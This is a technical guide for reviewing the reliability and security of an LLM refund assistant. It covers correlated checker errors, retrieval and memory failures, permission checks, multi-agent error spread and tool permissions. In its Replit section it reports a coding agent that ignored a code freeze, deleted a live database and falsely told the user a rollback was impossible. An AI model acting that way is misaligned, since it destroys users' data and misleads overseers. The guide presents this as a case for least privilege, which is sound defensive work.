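This is a common-cause failure, in which several components or safeguards fail together because they share a cause. Using a better second model or adding a third wouldn't fix it, as long as they all read the same text. A check protects against a wrong document only if it draws on other evidence. Here, a few lines of code could compare the policy's identifier with the retailer's list of policies in force.

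A reviewer should also ask what happens after the checker blocks something, because people are usually needed to recover from an error once it is caught. In the better of the two cases, the checker stops about 7.4% of all runs, and those customers get no answer until a member of staff deals with them. If it also wrongly blocks 5% of the correct refunds, staff receive another 4.5% of all runs.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

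Two models can also fail together when the document is right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

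Some of this agreement on wrong answers is less worrying than it looks. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two quite different models might choose the same one. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree with each other and be marked wrong. But the agreement matters when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

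For a checker, the important quantity is how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive it from three numbers. If the two models accept false claims at rates $a$ and $b$, and $c$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$ab + c\,\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

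If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of those claims. If the better model errs only on claims the other also gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5%, ten times as many, at the same individual error rates. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors gives 2.9%, and 0.26 gives 2.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on whether fixed statements were true. They took each verdict either from the model's text or from a probe, a simple read-out of its internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.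 Using a checker from another vendor therefore doesn't guarantee independence, and the checker's accuracy may matter more than its origin. The team can measure shared errors by counting how often the assistant and the checker are both wrong on cases with known answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared errors that doesn't require known answers. Each model separately judges a claim and its opposite, for instance that the policy allows this refund and that the policy forbids it. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because the test can't distinguish two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one from two models that are right.

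### What goes wrong in production

The withdrawn policy would not set off an alarm at the retailer, because health checks usually measure things like response time and error messages. The retriever returns documents, the model writes fluent emails, and the payment tool reports success, all at normal speed. This is silent degradation, in which output quality falls while every component's health check still passes.

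*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the most direct evidence of how often failures compound across components. Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' own systems. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or triggered a call to the engineer on duty. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories, according to where the failure began.

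| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share | Most common mode, as a share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched index, 10.7% |
| Generation (the model's output) | 31 | 20.7% | Falsehoods written from irrelevant documents, 8.0% |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | Timeouts that spread, 6.7% |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or loops, 6.0% |
| Integration (data passed between components) | 24 | 16.0% | Wrong conversion of data types, 5.3% |

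The categories are similar in size, so a review that concentrates on the model would miss most of the places where these failures began. Failures in one category can also lead to failures in another. Paul and Nandy report that retrieval failures multiplied later generation errors by 2.3, because a model given irrelevant documents still tries to write a coherent answer.

In one incident, a rebuild of the search index changed the scaling of the document vectors. About 40% of the retrieved documents were then irrelevant, and answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on F1, a score that combines precision and completeness and has a maximum of 1. Nobody noticed for eleven days. In a separate incident, a scheduled job re-indexed the documents with a new embedding model, but the system kept encoding users' questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents dropped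 from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned documents because it always returns the $k$ best matches, however bad they are, and the wrong answers continued for nine days until a user complained.

Tool and orchestration failures tended to be easier to notice. In eight of ten timeout incidents, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60% to 80% within minutes, because the orchestrator kept each unfinished request open, which tied up memory that other requests needed. In another case, a tool returned a malformed reply and the orchestrator retried without a pause or a limit, which cost $2,400 over a weekend.

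Silent degradation appeared in 51% of incidents and cascades in 34%. In 22%, an output had the right format but the wrong meaning and passed validation. Some incidents showed more than one of these patterns. Teams took 4.2 days on average to detect silent failures and 12 minutes to detect crashes.

Detection time largely determines the blast radius, which is how much harm one failure can do before someone stops it. Suppose the refund assistant pays 500 refunds a day and a bad index makes an extra 5% of them wrong. If the failure goes undetected for 4.2 days, it causes about 105 wrong refunds. If it is detected in 12 minutes, it probably causes none. The owner can also limit the damage without faster detection, for example by capping the assistant's total daily payout.

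Both the 51% and the 4.2 days are probably too low for systems of this kind, because incident reports can't include silent failures that nobody noticed. The shares by category are even less certain, because most of the open-source incidents come from users of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the companies' incidents come from a few organisations. The two researchers agreed well on how to sort the incidents (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences.

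### Patterns that contain a failure

Paul and Nandy then tested five defences by fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose and watching what happens. They built a system with six components: a query router, a retriever, a reranker that reorders the search results, a model, a tool executor and an orchestrator. For each of the 23 failure modes, they ran one scenario 100 times with each defence and 100 times without it.

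| Defence | How it works | Effect in the test system |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | After five failures in 30 seconds, stops waiting for a component and returns a prepared fallback | A failure reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Output quality gate | Scores one component's output before the next one uses it | Caught 73% of silent degradation |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory, connections and call allowance | Share of simultaneous requests affected fell from 78% to 28% |
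| Semantic validator | Checks that an output makes sense, beyond its format | Caught 81% of meaning errors that had passed format checks |
| Typed interface | Enforces declared data types wherever components exchange data | Removed 92% of integration failures |

With three or more defences, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, 71% less than the 28.7 minutes it took with unstructured monitoring alone. The slides for Paul and Nandy's talk give 40% as the largest reduction from any single defence, but the paper gives it as the largest share of failure modes that any one defence addresses. On either reading, a team will probably need several defences.

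A quality gate can catch some retrieval failures but not others. The gate in the experiment checked that the average similarity of retrieved documents stayed above 0.62, so it would have caught the fall from 0.78 to 0.41 on the first day. It wouldn't catch the retailer's withdrawn policy, which can score as high as the current one. A second gate, which compared the model's answer with the retrieved text, would also miss this error because the answer agrees with the withdrawn policy. Like the checker, this gate shares a cause of failure with the model, since both rely on the retrieved text.

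The percentages are evidence that a defence can work, but they don't reliably predict how well it would work in another system. Paul and Nandy tested one six-component design outside production, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, two small and now old models. They took the scenarios from the same list of failure modes that the defences were meant to address. They also acknowledge that unstructured monitoring is a weak baseline, because many teams already retry failed calls with increasing pauses, and the study didn't compare the defences with that practice. Real silent failures took days to detect, while the undefended test system recovered in under half an hour, so the experiment may not have reproduced what makes these failures harmful.

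The defences also have drawbacks. Quality gates typically delayed each request by 120 milliseconds, semantic validators added 80 to 150 milliseconds, and isolation raised peak memory use by 18%. None of this would be a problem for a refund assistant, whose customers expect to wait a few seconds anyway. Circuit breakers need more thought, because a tripped breaker makes the system return fallback answers for at least 30 seconds, and someone has to decide what a safe fallback is. At the retailer, the fallback should be a handover to staff, because declining the refund would turn a technical fault into a wrong decision.

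### Errors passing between agents

If the retailer divides the assistant's work among three agents, the series formula also applies to the agents. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents with different subtasks can't substitute for each other, so all of them have to succeed. Three agents that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed about 86% of the time. Any benefit from dividing the work has to come from each agent doing its smaller job better, or from the agents catching each other's mistakes.

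The best-known study of how such teams fail is Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which introduced a classification called MAST. It covers 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. Human experts developed the categories on a smaller set of traces and reached a kappa of 0.88. The 14 failure modes fall into three groups:

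- System design accounts for 44.2% of the failures. Examples are agents that disobey the task specification (11.8%) and agents that repeat steps they have already finished.
- Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. An agent may fail to ask for clarification (6.8%), drift away from its task (7.4%) or ignore what another agent told it (1.9%).
- Verification accounts for 23.5%. The team stops too early, skips checks, or checks a wrong result and passes it (9.1%).

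Much of this has little to do with the model's ability. Adding a verification step raised one system's success by 15.6%, but many failures remained. The models were older, and failure rates have probably fallen since. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to its own agents, found consistently fewer failures with Gemini-3-Flash than with the other two models it tested. Verification failures were still a strong sign that the whole task would fail.

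MAST also fits some designs better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's traces come from teams with a shared orchestrator and workspace. When agents work for different people and keep private information, some of MAST's 14 failure modes cannot occur and new ones appear. A retailer whose assistant deals with customers' own agents would need to look for the new modes as well as the MAST modes that still apply.

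MAST counts failures after the fact. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how one error spreads through teams of three or four agents built with six common frameworks. They put a single false statement, a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents whose output repeated the notice or relied on it. In five frameworks every agent ended up doing so, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did on average. The teams included agents with a reviewing role, so this looks like the checker's problem again, since a reviewer that reads only what other agents wrote has little chance of spotting a plausible notice that is out of date.

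How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error planted in the manager reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% of them in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. At the retailer, whichever agent passes the policy to all the others deserves the closest examination.

Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. In a simplified version, if an agent reads $m$ colleagues who have all adopted the error, and each has a chance $\beta$ of passing it on in a round, the agent adopts it with probability

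$$1 - (1 - \beta)^m.$$

In a test with five agents that all read each other, the estimated probability $\beta$ that one mistaken agent convinces another was 0.37. At that rate, three mistaken agents would convince another 75% of the time, even if all three got the error from the same source. The agents were passing on a meaningless codeword, so the estimate measures copying more than belief.

Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign from this model, $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, which they call a heuristic. Here $\delta$ is the rate at which agents drop the error, and $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages feed back to agents who have already spoken. Five agents who all read each other have $\rho(A) = 4$, well past the warning threshold. In a one-way pipeline nothing feeds back, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the test signals no danger, yet LangChain's one-way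 pipeline still passed the error to nearly every agent. The test detects errors that grow through repetition but not errors that simply flow downstream, so it can't show that a pipeline is safe.

Early correction limits how much has to be undone. In one framework, a correction at the second step came after one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds. These figures don't measure how hard that work was to repair. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits messages into single claims, checks them and sends false ones back. The checks helped only when the system acted on them. When the filter checked claims but didn't block false ones, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the planted claim, hardly more than the 2.2% with no filter.

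### How the arrangement of agents affects errors

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design, using the same tools and matched computing budgets. They report an "error amplification" factor for each kind, with a single agent at 1.0:

| Design | How the agents work together | Amplification factor | Average success |
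|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Separately, with the results simply joined at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | By debating with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator and with each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralised | Through a coordinator who checks their work | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents estimates how much extra work arises from failures of coordination, based on the text the agents produced. It does not mean that they make 17 times as many errors, as the last column shows. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For centralised teams, the ratio is almost exactly 1. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other features of the designs, the amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict success.

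The ordering of the designs is still informative. Teams in which a coordinator or the other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The kind of task made a bigger difference. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into separate questions, centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

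Adding agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold comes from six benchmarks and may not carry over to customer service. But the refund assistant already succeeds 89.4% of the time, and its steps depend on each other, since it must read the policy before deciding on a refund. If the team proposes to split it into three agents, the reviewer should ask for a comparison with the single agent on the same requests that counts wrong refunds separately from requests that staff had to finish.

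## Examining retrieval and memory

In the made-up figures for the refund assistant, nearly half of all failures began when retrieval returned the wrong policy text, and neither the model nor the checker could correct the error. Retrieval also determines whose data reaches the model. A reviewer should therefore examine retrieval separately, along with memory, which the assistant reads in much the same way.

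### The retrieval path in order

The reviewer can follow a single policy clause from its source document to the text the model reads, with a question at each step.

1. Who can write to the source? At the retailer, two people in the legal department edit the policies, while any customer can add to the tickets. An honest mistake in a document can cause wrong refunds without any attacker, and a hostile document can also carry instructions.
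2. How does the team split the documents? If the splitter cuts every 300 words, "we refund damaged goods" may end up in one chunk and "except clearance items" in the next, and the retriever may return only the first. Reading twenty random chunks takes ten minutes and shows whether they have kept their titles, dates and exceptions.
3. Do the index and the live queries use the same embedding model, the model that turns text into vectors? A mismatch caused the nine days of wrong answers described earlier. The orchestrator can compare the two version numbers and refuse to start if they differ.
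4. How old can the index be? With a nightly update, a policy that changes at nine in the morning stays wrong for most of a day. Deletion needs its own test, because some indexing jobs add new documents without removing old ones. The team can publish a dummy policy, withdraw it, and search for it the next day.
5. How does the system rank results and where does it cut them off? For the cracked kettle, old tickets took four of the five places. Searching the two collections separately would guarantee some places for policies. A rule that excludes policies no longer in force also belongs at this step, since similarity scores can't do that job.
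6. What happens when nothing relevant turns up? The retriever returns something regardless, so the team needs a minimum score or a separate check, and a safe outcome such as a handover to staff. Ten questions that the policies don't cover make a reasonable first test.

Retrieving more chunks to avoid missing the right one can make the answers worse. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B on a list of 455 numbered facts in which later facts replaced earlier ones. The model answered 45% of 100 questions correctly with about four facts retrieved per question, but only 32% with about 34 facts, even though the newest fact was present every time.

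Most of the errors came on questions where the list also held an older answer. To isolate this effect, Poikarayil and colleagues kept the text at four facts and told the models that higher numbers were newer. On 74 questions, they then replaced one unrelated fact with the obsolete version of the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B, and every new error repeated the obsolete answer.

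The effect may be weaker at the retailer because many of the old values in the experiment matched real-world knowledge (the list first gave the true author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then a false one), whereas no model has strong priors about a retailer's time limits. But removing old versions is easier than relying on the model to choose correctly. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that does part of this when documents arrive. A model compares each new chunk with similar ones in the index, and the user resolves any contradiction. At the retailer, whoever publishes a new policy could settle the conflict before a customer asks about it.

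### Permission checks at query time

An indexing program has to read every document it indexes, so teams tend to give it broad access. Once it has copied the text into the index, the permissions on the original files no longer protect the copy. If the assistant searches under the program's account, anyone who can chat with the assistant can search everything the program could read, including documents they couldn't open themselves.

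The remedy is to check permissions on every query. In the mechanism that Microsoft documents for its Azure AI Search service, the indexing job stores the list of permitted users $U_d$ and permitted groups $G_d$ with each document $d$. The application sends the user's identity along with the query. The search service looks up the user's groups and adds a filter, so that user $u$ with groups $G(u)$ receives $d$ only if

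$$u \in U_d \quad \text{or} \quad G(u) \cap G_d \neq \emptyset.$$

The permission filter should run inside the search. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), a post by its engineers, warns that if the filter runs afterwards, restricted text has already reached the application. Late filtering also leaves the user with fewer results, because restricted documents take up some of the $k$ places.

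Even a correctly placed filter can return documents the user shouldn't see. The index holds a copy of the permissions, so an employee who loses access to a file can still find its text until the next indexing run. Azure AI Search also limits the number of permission entries per file to 32 for one kind of storage and 1,000 for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and it may not enforce entries beyond the limit. Two preview versions from 2025 returned every document if the application sent a valid service key but no user identity. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, but it is still worth testing any search service with a query that has no user identity.

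The original permissions may also be too generous. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files, shows employees only what they already have permission to see. According to the security experts in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), the problem is that employees have permission to see so much. A salary spreadsheet that someone once shared with the whole company may have stayed private only because nobody knew where to look. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) covers a study by the software vendor Syskit, which found that only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review.

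Fixed rules are better suited to preventing leaks than models that judge whether a passage looks confidential. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, cites a test in which enforcing permissions inside the database cut leakage between customers' data from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. A true rate of up to about 0.3% could still produce zero leaks in 1,000 queries, so the main argument for fixed rules is that they give the same result every time, though they depend on accurate labels. By contrast, a filter that tried to recognise confidential material caught only 74% of it when users left project names out of their questions.

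The refund assistant's retrieval filter should check the customer's permissions rather than staff permissions, because customers read the answers. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that everyone who receives an output must have the right to see all the content in it. The retailer's retriever should therefore not return other customers' tickets unless the team has removed names, addresses and order details. The team can test this by planting an invented detail in one customer's ticket and asking for it as another customer.

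### Four measures on one question

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked five weeks ago, requests a refund, and asks who pays for return postage. The answer is split across two chunks. The current damage clause allows 60 days to report damage, and the postage clause says the retailer pays for returns when it owes a refund. The withdrawn damage clause, which is still in the index, allowed only 30 days.

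Recall at $k$ measures how much of the relevant material the retriever found:

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{relevant chunks among the first } k}{\text{all relevant chunks}}.$$

Sufficiency of context is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the retrieved text contains enough to answer the question. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved text supports. Citation correctness is the share of citations that point to a passage supporting the claim they accompany. The table applies these measures to two invented runs with $k = 5$. In both runs, old tickets fill the remaining places.

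| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text retrieved | Current damage clause | Withdrawn damage clause, postage clause |
| Claims in the answer | The limit is 60 days; a refund is due; the retailer pays postage | The limit is 30 days; no refund is due; the customer pays postage |
| Recall at 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sufficient context | No | Yes |
| Faithfulness | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Citation correctness | 1/2 | 3/3 |
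| Correct under current policy | Yes | No |

In run A, the model correctly guessed that the retailer pays postage, but it cited the damage clause, which doesn't mention postage. In run B, the answer was completely faithful to the retrieved text and every citation was correct, but it wrongly denied the customer a refund.

Sufficiency, faithfulness and citation correctness all take the retrieved text as given, so they can't be used to detect that it is out of date. Recall uses outside information, namely which chunks someone marked as relevant in advance. But if that person marked the withdrawn clause before the policy changed and nobody updated the test set, run B would score 2/2 on recall as well. The reviewer should ask for a fifth number, the share of answers that are correct under current policy, and for the date when someone last checked the expected answers.

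### What happens when the context is insufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the sufficiency measure, which counts a context as sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. Judging this does not require knowing the right answer, so a live system can do it before replying. However, a sufficient context may support a wrong answer, as in run B. A context that contradicts itself is insufficient unless it also shows which version applies, so the context would be insufficient if the retriever returned both damage clauses without dates.

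Joren and colleagues first had people label 115 question-context pairs by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with those labels 93% of the time. They then used it to label questions from three public test sets, 452 from FreshQA and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA. In Musique, which supplies its own documents, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context. Allowing more text soon stopped helping, as raising the limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) made almost no difference to the share of questions with sufficient context.

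Adding documents improved overall accuracy but made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the study, adds that Google's smaller Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Questions with insufficient context may be harder than average, so the documents probably don't account for the whole increase.

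Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers. The models were still right on 35% to 62% of those questions, and Joren and colleagues believe this is mostly because the models knew the answers from training. They therefore used a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence, and declined to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Among the questions still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. In one case, Gemma on Musique, the sufficiency label added nothing.

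The simple rule makes more sense for the retailer. No model has learned the retailer's postage rules in training, so a model that answers correctly from insufficient context would usually be guessing, as in run A. The models in the study are at least two generations old, so the retailer should measure these rates on its own system.

Checking whether retrieved text is sufficient does little against text that is complete but false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models on questions with five retrieved passages, with instructions to decline if the passages lacked the answer. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 3% of the time. When one passage contained a plausible false answer, they answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the false one. Comparing each answer with the model's answer without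 documents reduced the 41.6% rate to 13.3%, but also rejected many correct answers. This comparison would hardly help the retailer, whose model has no independent knowledge of the policy.

Like tests on harmful requests, tests of refusal need to include questions that the system should answer. On *RefusalBench* (2025), the best model correctly refused 73.0% of the time with a single document, and the best result with several documents was 47.4%. GPT-4o seldom missed a case that called for refusal, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

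### Memory as text the system wrote itself

The assistant also searches its notes on customers, so the same questions apply to them. The answers tend to be worse, because nobody edits the notes the way the legal department edits a policy.

In practice, customers can write to this collection. If a customer claims that someone promised a full refund and the assistant notes "customer was promised a full refund", the next run will treat the claim as a fact. Code should attach the date, the customer's account and the source to every note. The reviewer should check that refund amounts and approvals never come from notes, since both should come from the order records.

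Notes can go out of date without anyone contradicting them. Suppose a note reads "leave parcels with the neighbour at number 12", and the customer later asks for a doorbell for a new flat. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether systems notice such changes, using 400 invented scenarios hidden in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing systems, at 55.2% overall. The table breaks down its results by kind of question and by whether the new message changed the remembered fact itself or something related to it.

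| Kind of question | The fact itself changed | A related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Assumes that the old fact still holds | 30% | 14% |
| Makes an ordinary request that depends on it | 71% | 55% |

Direct questions are the easiest tests to write, and they give the most flattering results. Real customers are more likely to write things like "send it to the neighbour as usual", which assumes the old fact.

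Better search would not fix most of this. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory frameworks in the study, found the new message in 77.5% of the cases where the question assumed the old fact, and still failed 99% of those. Chao and colleagues had more success with a prototype that checks whether each related older note is still true when new information arrives. It raised the score of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the same team designed both the prototype and the test. The retailer can start with simpler measures, such as deleting delivery notes after 90 days and giving staff a screen on which to correct notes. The reviewer should check that correcting a note also corrects any summary the system made from it.

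Memory can also leak between users. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users, by pooling 763 of their past logins in one store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search returned another user's login. Across 54 configurations of the store and search, the rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user eliminated these leaks.

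The agents rarely used the logins they found this way. But in a stress test where memory lacked the user's own login and presented someone else's as the user's, seven models used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. Naming the owner in each note, with everything else unchanged, cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Wrong names brought much of the misuse back, so the owner's name has to come from the login system, not the conversation. So and colleagues treat names as a second layer behind access control. They also found 29 runs in which the agent acted in another person's account but still passed AppWorld's check for task success, so the retailer's tests should check every account a run touches.

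Separate stores can still leak through mistakes in ordinary code. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system that extracted facts from users' notes and saved them without an owner. The system treated such facts as shared, so everyone could read that Alice was meeting Mallory at three o'clock. The developers caught the bug before it affected outside users and fixed it with one line of code. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent could fetch another group's record if it had the record's identifier, because lookups by identifier checked only the agent's organisation. After a fix, all 36 further attempts failed.

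The reviewer should therefore have the team test every way of reading memory, including background jobs that summarise notes. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) offers a suitable method, which is to plant invented private facts in files with neutral names, let the agent work normally, and then look for those facts in the text passed to the memory writer, in the user's own store and in other users' stores.

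### Long context windows and agents that search for themselves

Newer designs may make parts of this examination unnecessary. Some models can read an entire document collection at once, and some agents search again when the first attempt fails. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one agent checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient, identifies what is missing and starts another search. It reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval, and 90.1% accuracy on 824 questions when the system had to choose among four document collections. These are Google's figures for its own product, but the approach does address a weakness of single searches, which often find only part of the answer.

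Long contexts help too. *Knowing the Store* (2026) cites a test with questions that required combining several remembered facts, some of which later facts had replaced. No memory mechanism got more than 7% right, while the best model reading the full history got 28%. Reading the full history still doesn't ensure that a model applies the latest version of a fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% on STALE with the whole conversation in its context, so a retriever could not have caused its errors. Newer models will probably do better.

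If the retailer's policies fill forty pages, the orchestrator could include all of them in every request. Recall would then always be 100%, and the reviewer would not need to ask about chunks, embedding models or cut-offs. The reviewer would still need to know who can edit the policies and whether the old ones have been removed. The orchestrator can't include all the tickets and notes, however much text the model can read, because the customer has no right to see most of them.

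An agent that runs its own searches makes more queries, and each one needs a permission check for the customer it is serving. Its sufficiency check still does not detect withdrawn text. The withdrawn damage clause appears to answer the question completely, so the agent has no reason to search again. To investigate a wrong refund, staff need a record of every search in the trace. *AGL-1* (2026) proposes recording at least the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision and its reason, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. The version number would show staff that the assistant had read last year's policy.

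## Examining tools, permissions and human approval

A wrong document does little damage until the system acts on it. If the refund assistant could only draft replies for staff, retrieving last year's policy would waste a few minutes of someone's time. Because the assistant can pay refunds, the same mistake can lose as much money as the refund tool allows. The reviewer needs to know that limit and whether the staff who approve larger refunds would notice a bad one.

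### Building the permission table

A reviewer might fill in the permission table as follows on a first pass over the refund assistant. A service account belongs to a program rather than a person.

| Tool | What it reads | What it changes | Whose identity it uses | Can anyone undo it? | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Any customer's orders, address and phone number | Nothing | Service account with access to all orders | Nobody can take back a disclosure | None |
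| Email | Nothing | Sends any text to any address | Customer service mailbox | No | None |
| Customer notes | Nothing | Adds a note to any customer's record | The same service account as order lookup | Yes, once someone notices | 500 characters per note |
| Refund | Payment records | Pays money to the customer's card | Finance service account | Only if the customer agrees to pay it back | Staff approval above £200 |

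The entries should come from the tools' code and account settings. The reviewer can then check them by calling each tool without the model and making requests that ought to fail, such as a £201 refund without approval, a lookup of another customer's order, or an email to an address that isn't on any order. If a tool accepts such a request, the limit exists only in the prompt.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool with four hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The hints indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches people or systems outside a closed domain. An unlabelled tool is treated by default as one that can make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and reaches outside a closed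 domain. Reviewers can use the hints as questions to ask about a tool, but not as evidence of what it does, because a tool labelled read-only can still delete files.

The important thing to check about the refund tool is whether a repeated call could pay the customer twice. The team can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment system ignore any request that reuses one. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that the protocol does not enforce such protection and that developers may overlook it.

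### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database that it had no need to access. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code freeze", when it had been told to change nothing. According to SaaStr, its instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters.

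The freeze was only an instruction in a chat. Replit applications at the time used a single database for development and live data, and the agent could run destructive commands on it. A reviewer could have seen the problem in a permission table without knowing anything about the model, because the row for this database tool would have had "all live data" under what it changes and "none" under limits outside the model.

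The answer in the column on undoing effects should come from a restore that someone has carried out, never from the model. In the same incident, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The answer can also differ between databases. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring a production database is a separate procedure.

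The Stack was sceptical about the incident, noting that Lemkin had not published the full prompts and that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. The objection to "production" is fair as a point about the size of the loss, but why the agent ran the command remains unclear. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is just more generated text. Still, the agent did have access to the live database, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion should never be possible. The company responded by automatically separating development databases from production databases. An agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it, however badly it follows instructions.

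### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK apply this principle to AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from May 2026. They recommend limiting an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes it needs, with credentials that expire when the job is done.

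The refund assistant's order lookup breaks this rule in a way that is easy to miss. Over a day, the assistant needs access to all customers' orders because any customer might write in, but it needs only one customer's orders in each conversation. This difference creates a confused deputy problem, in which a program acts for someone who has fewer rights than it does.

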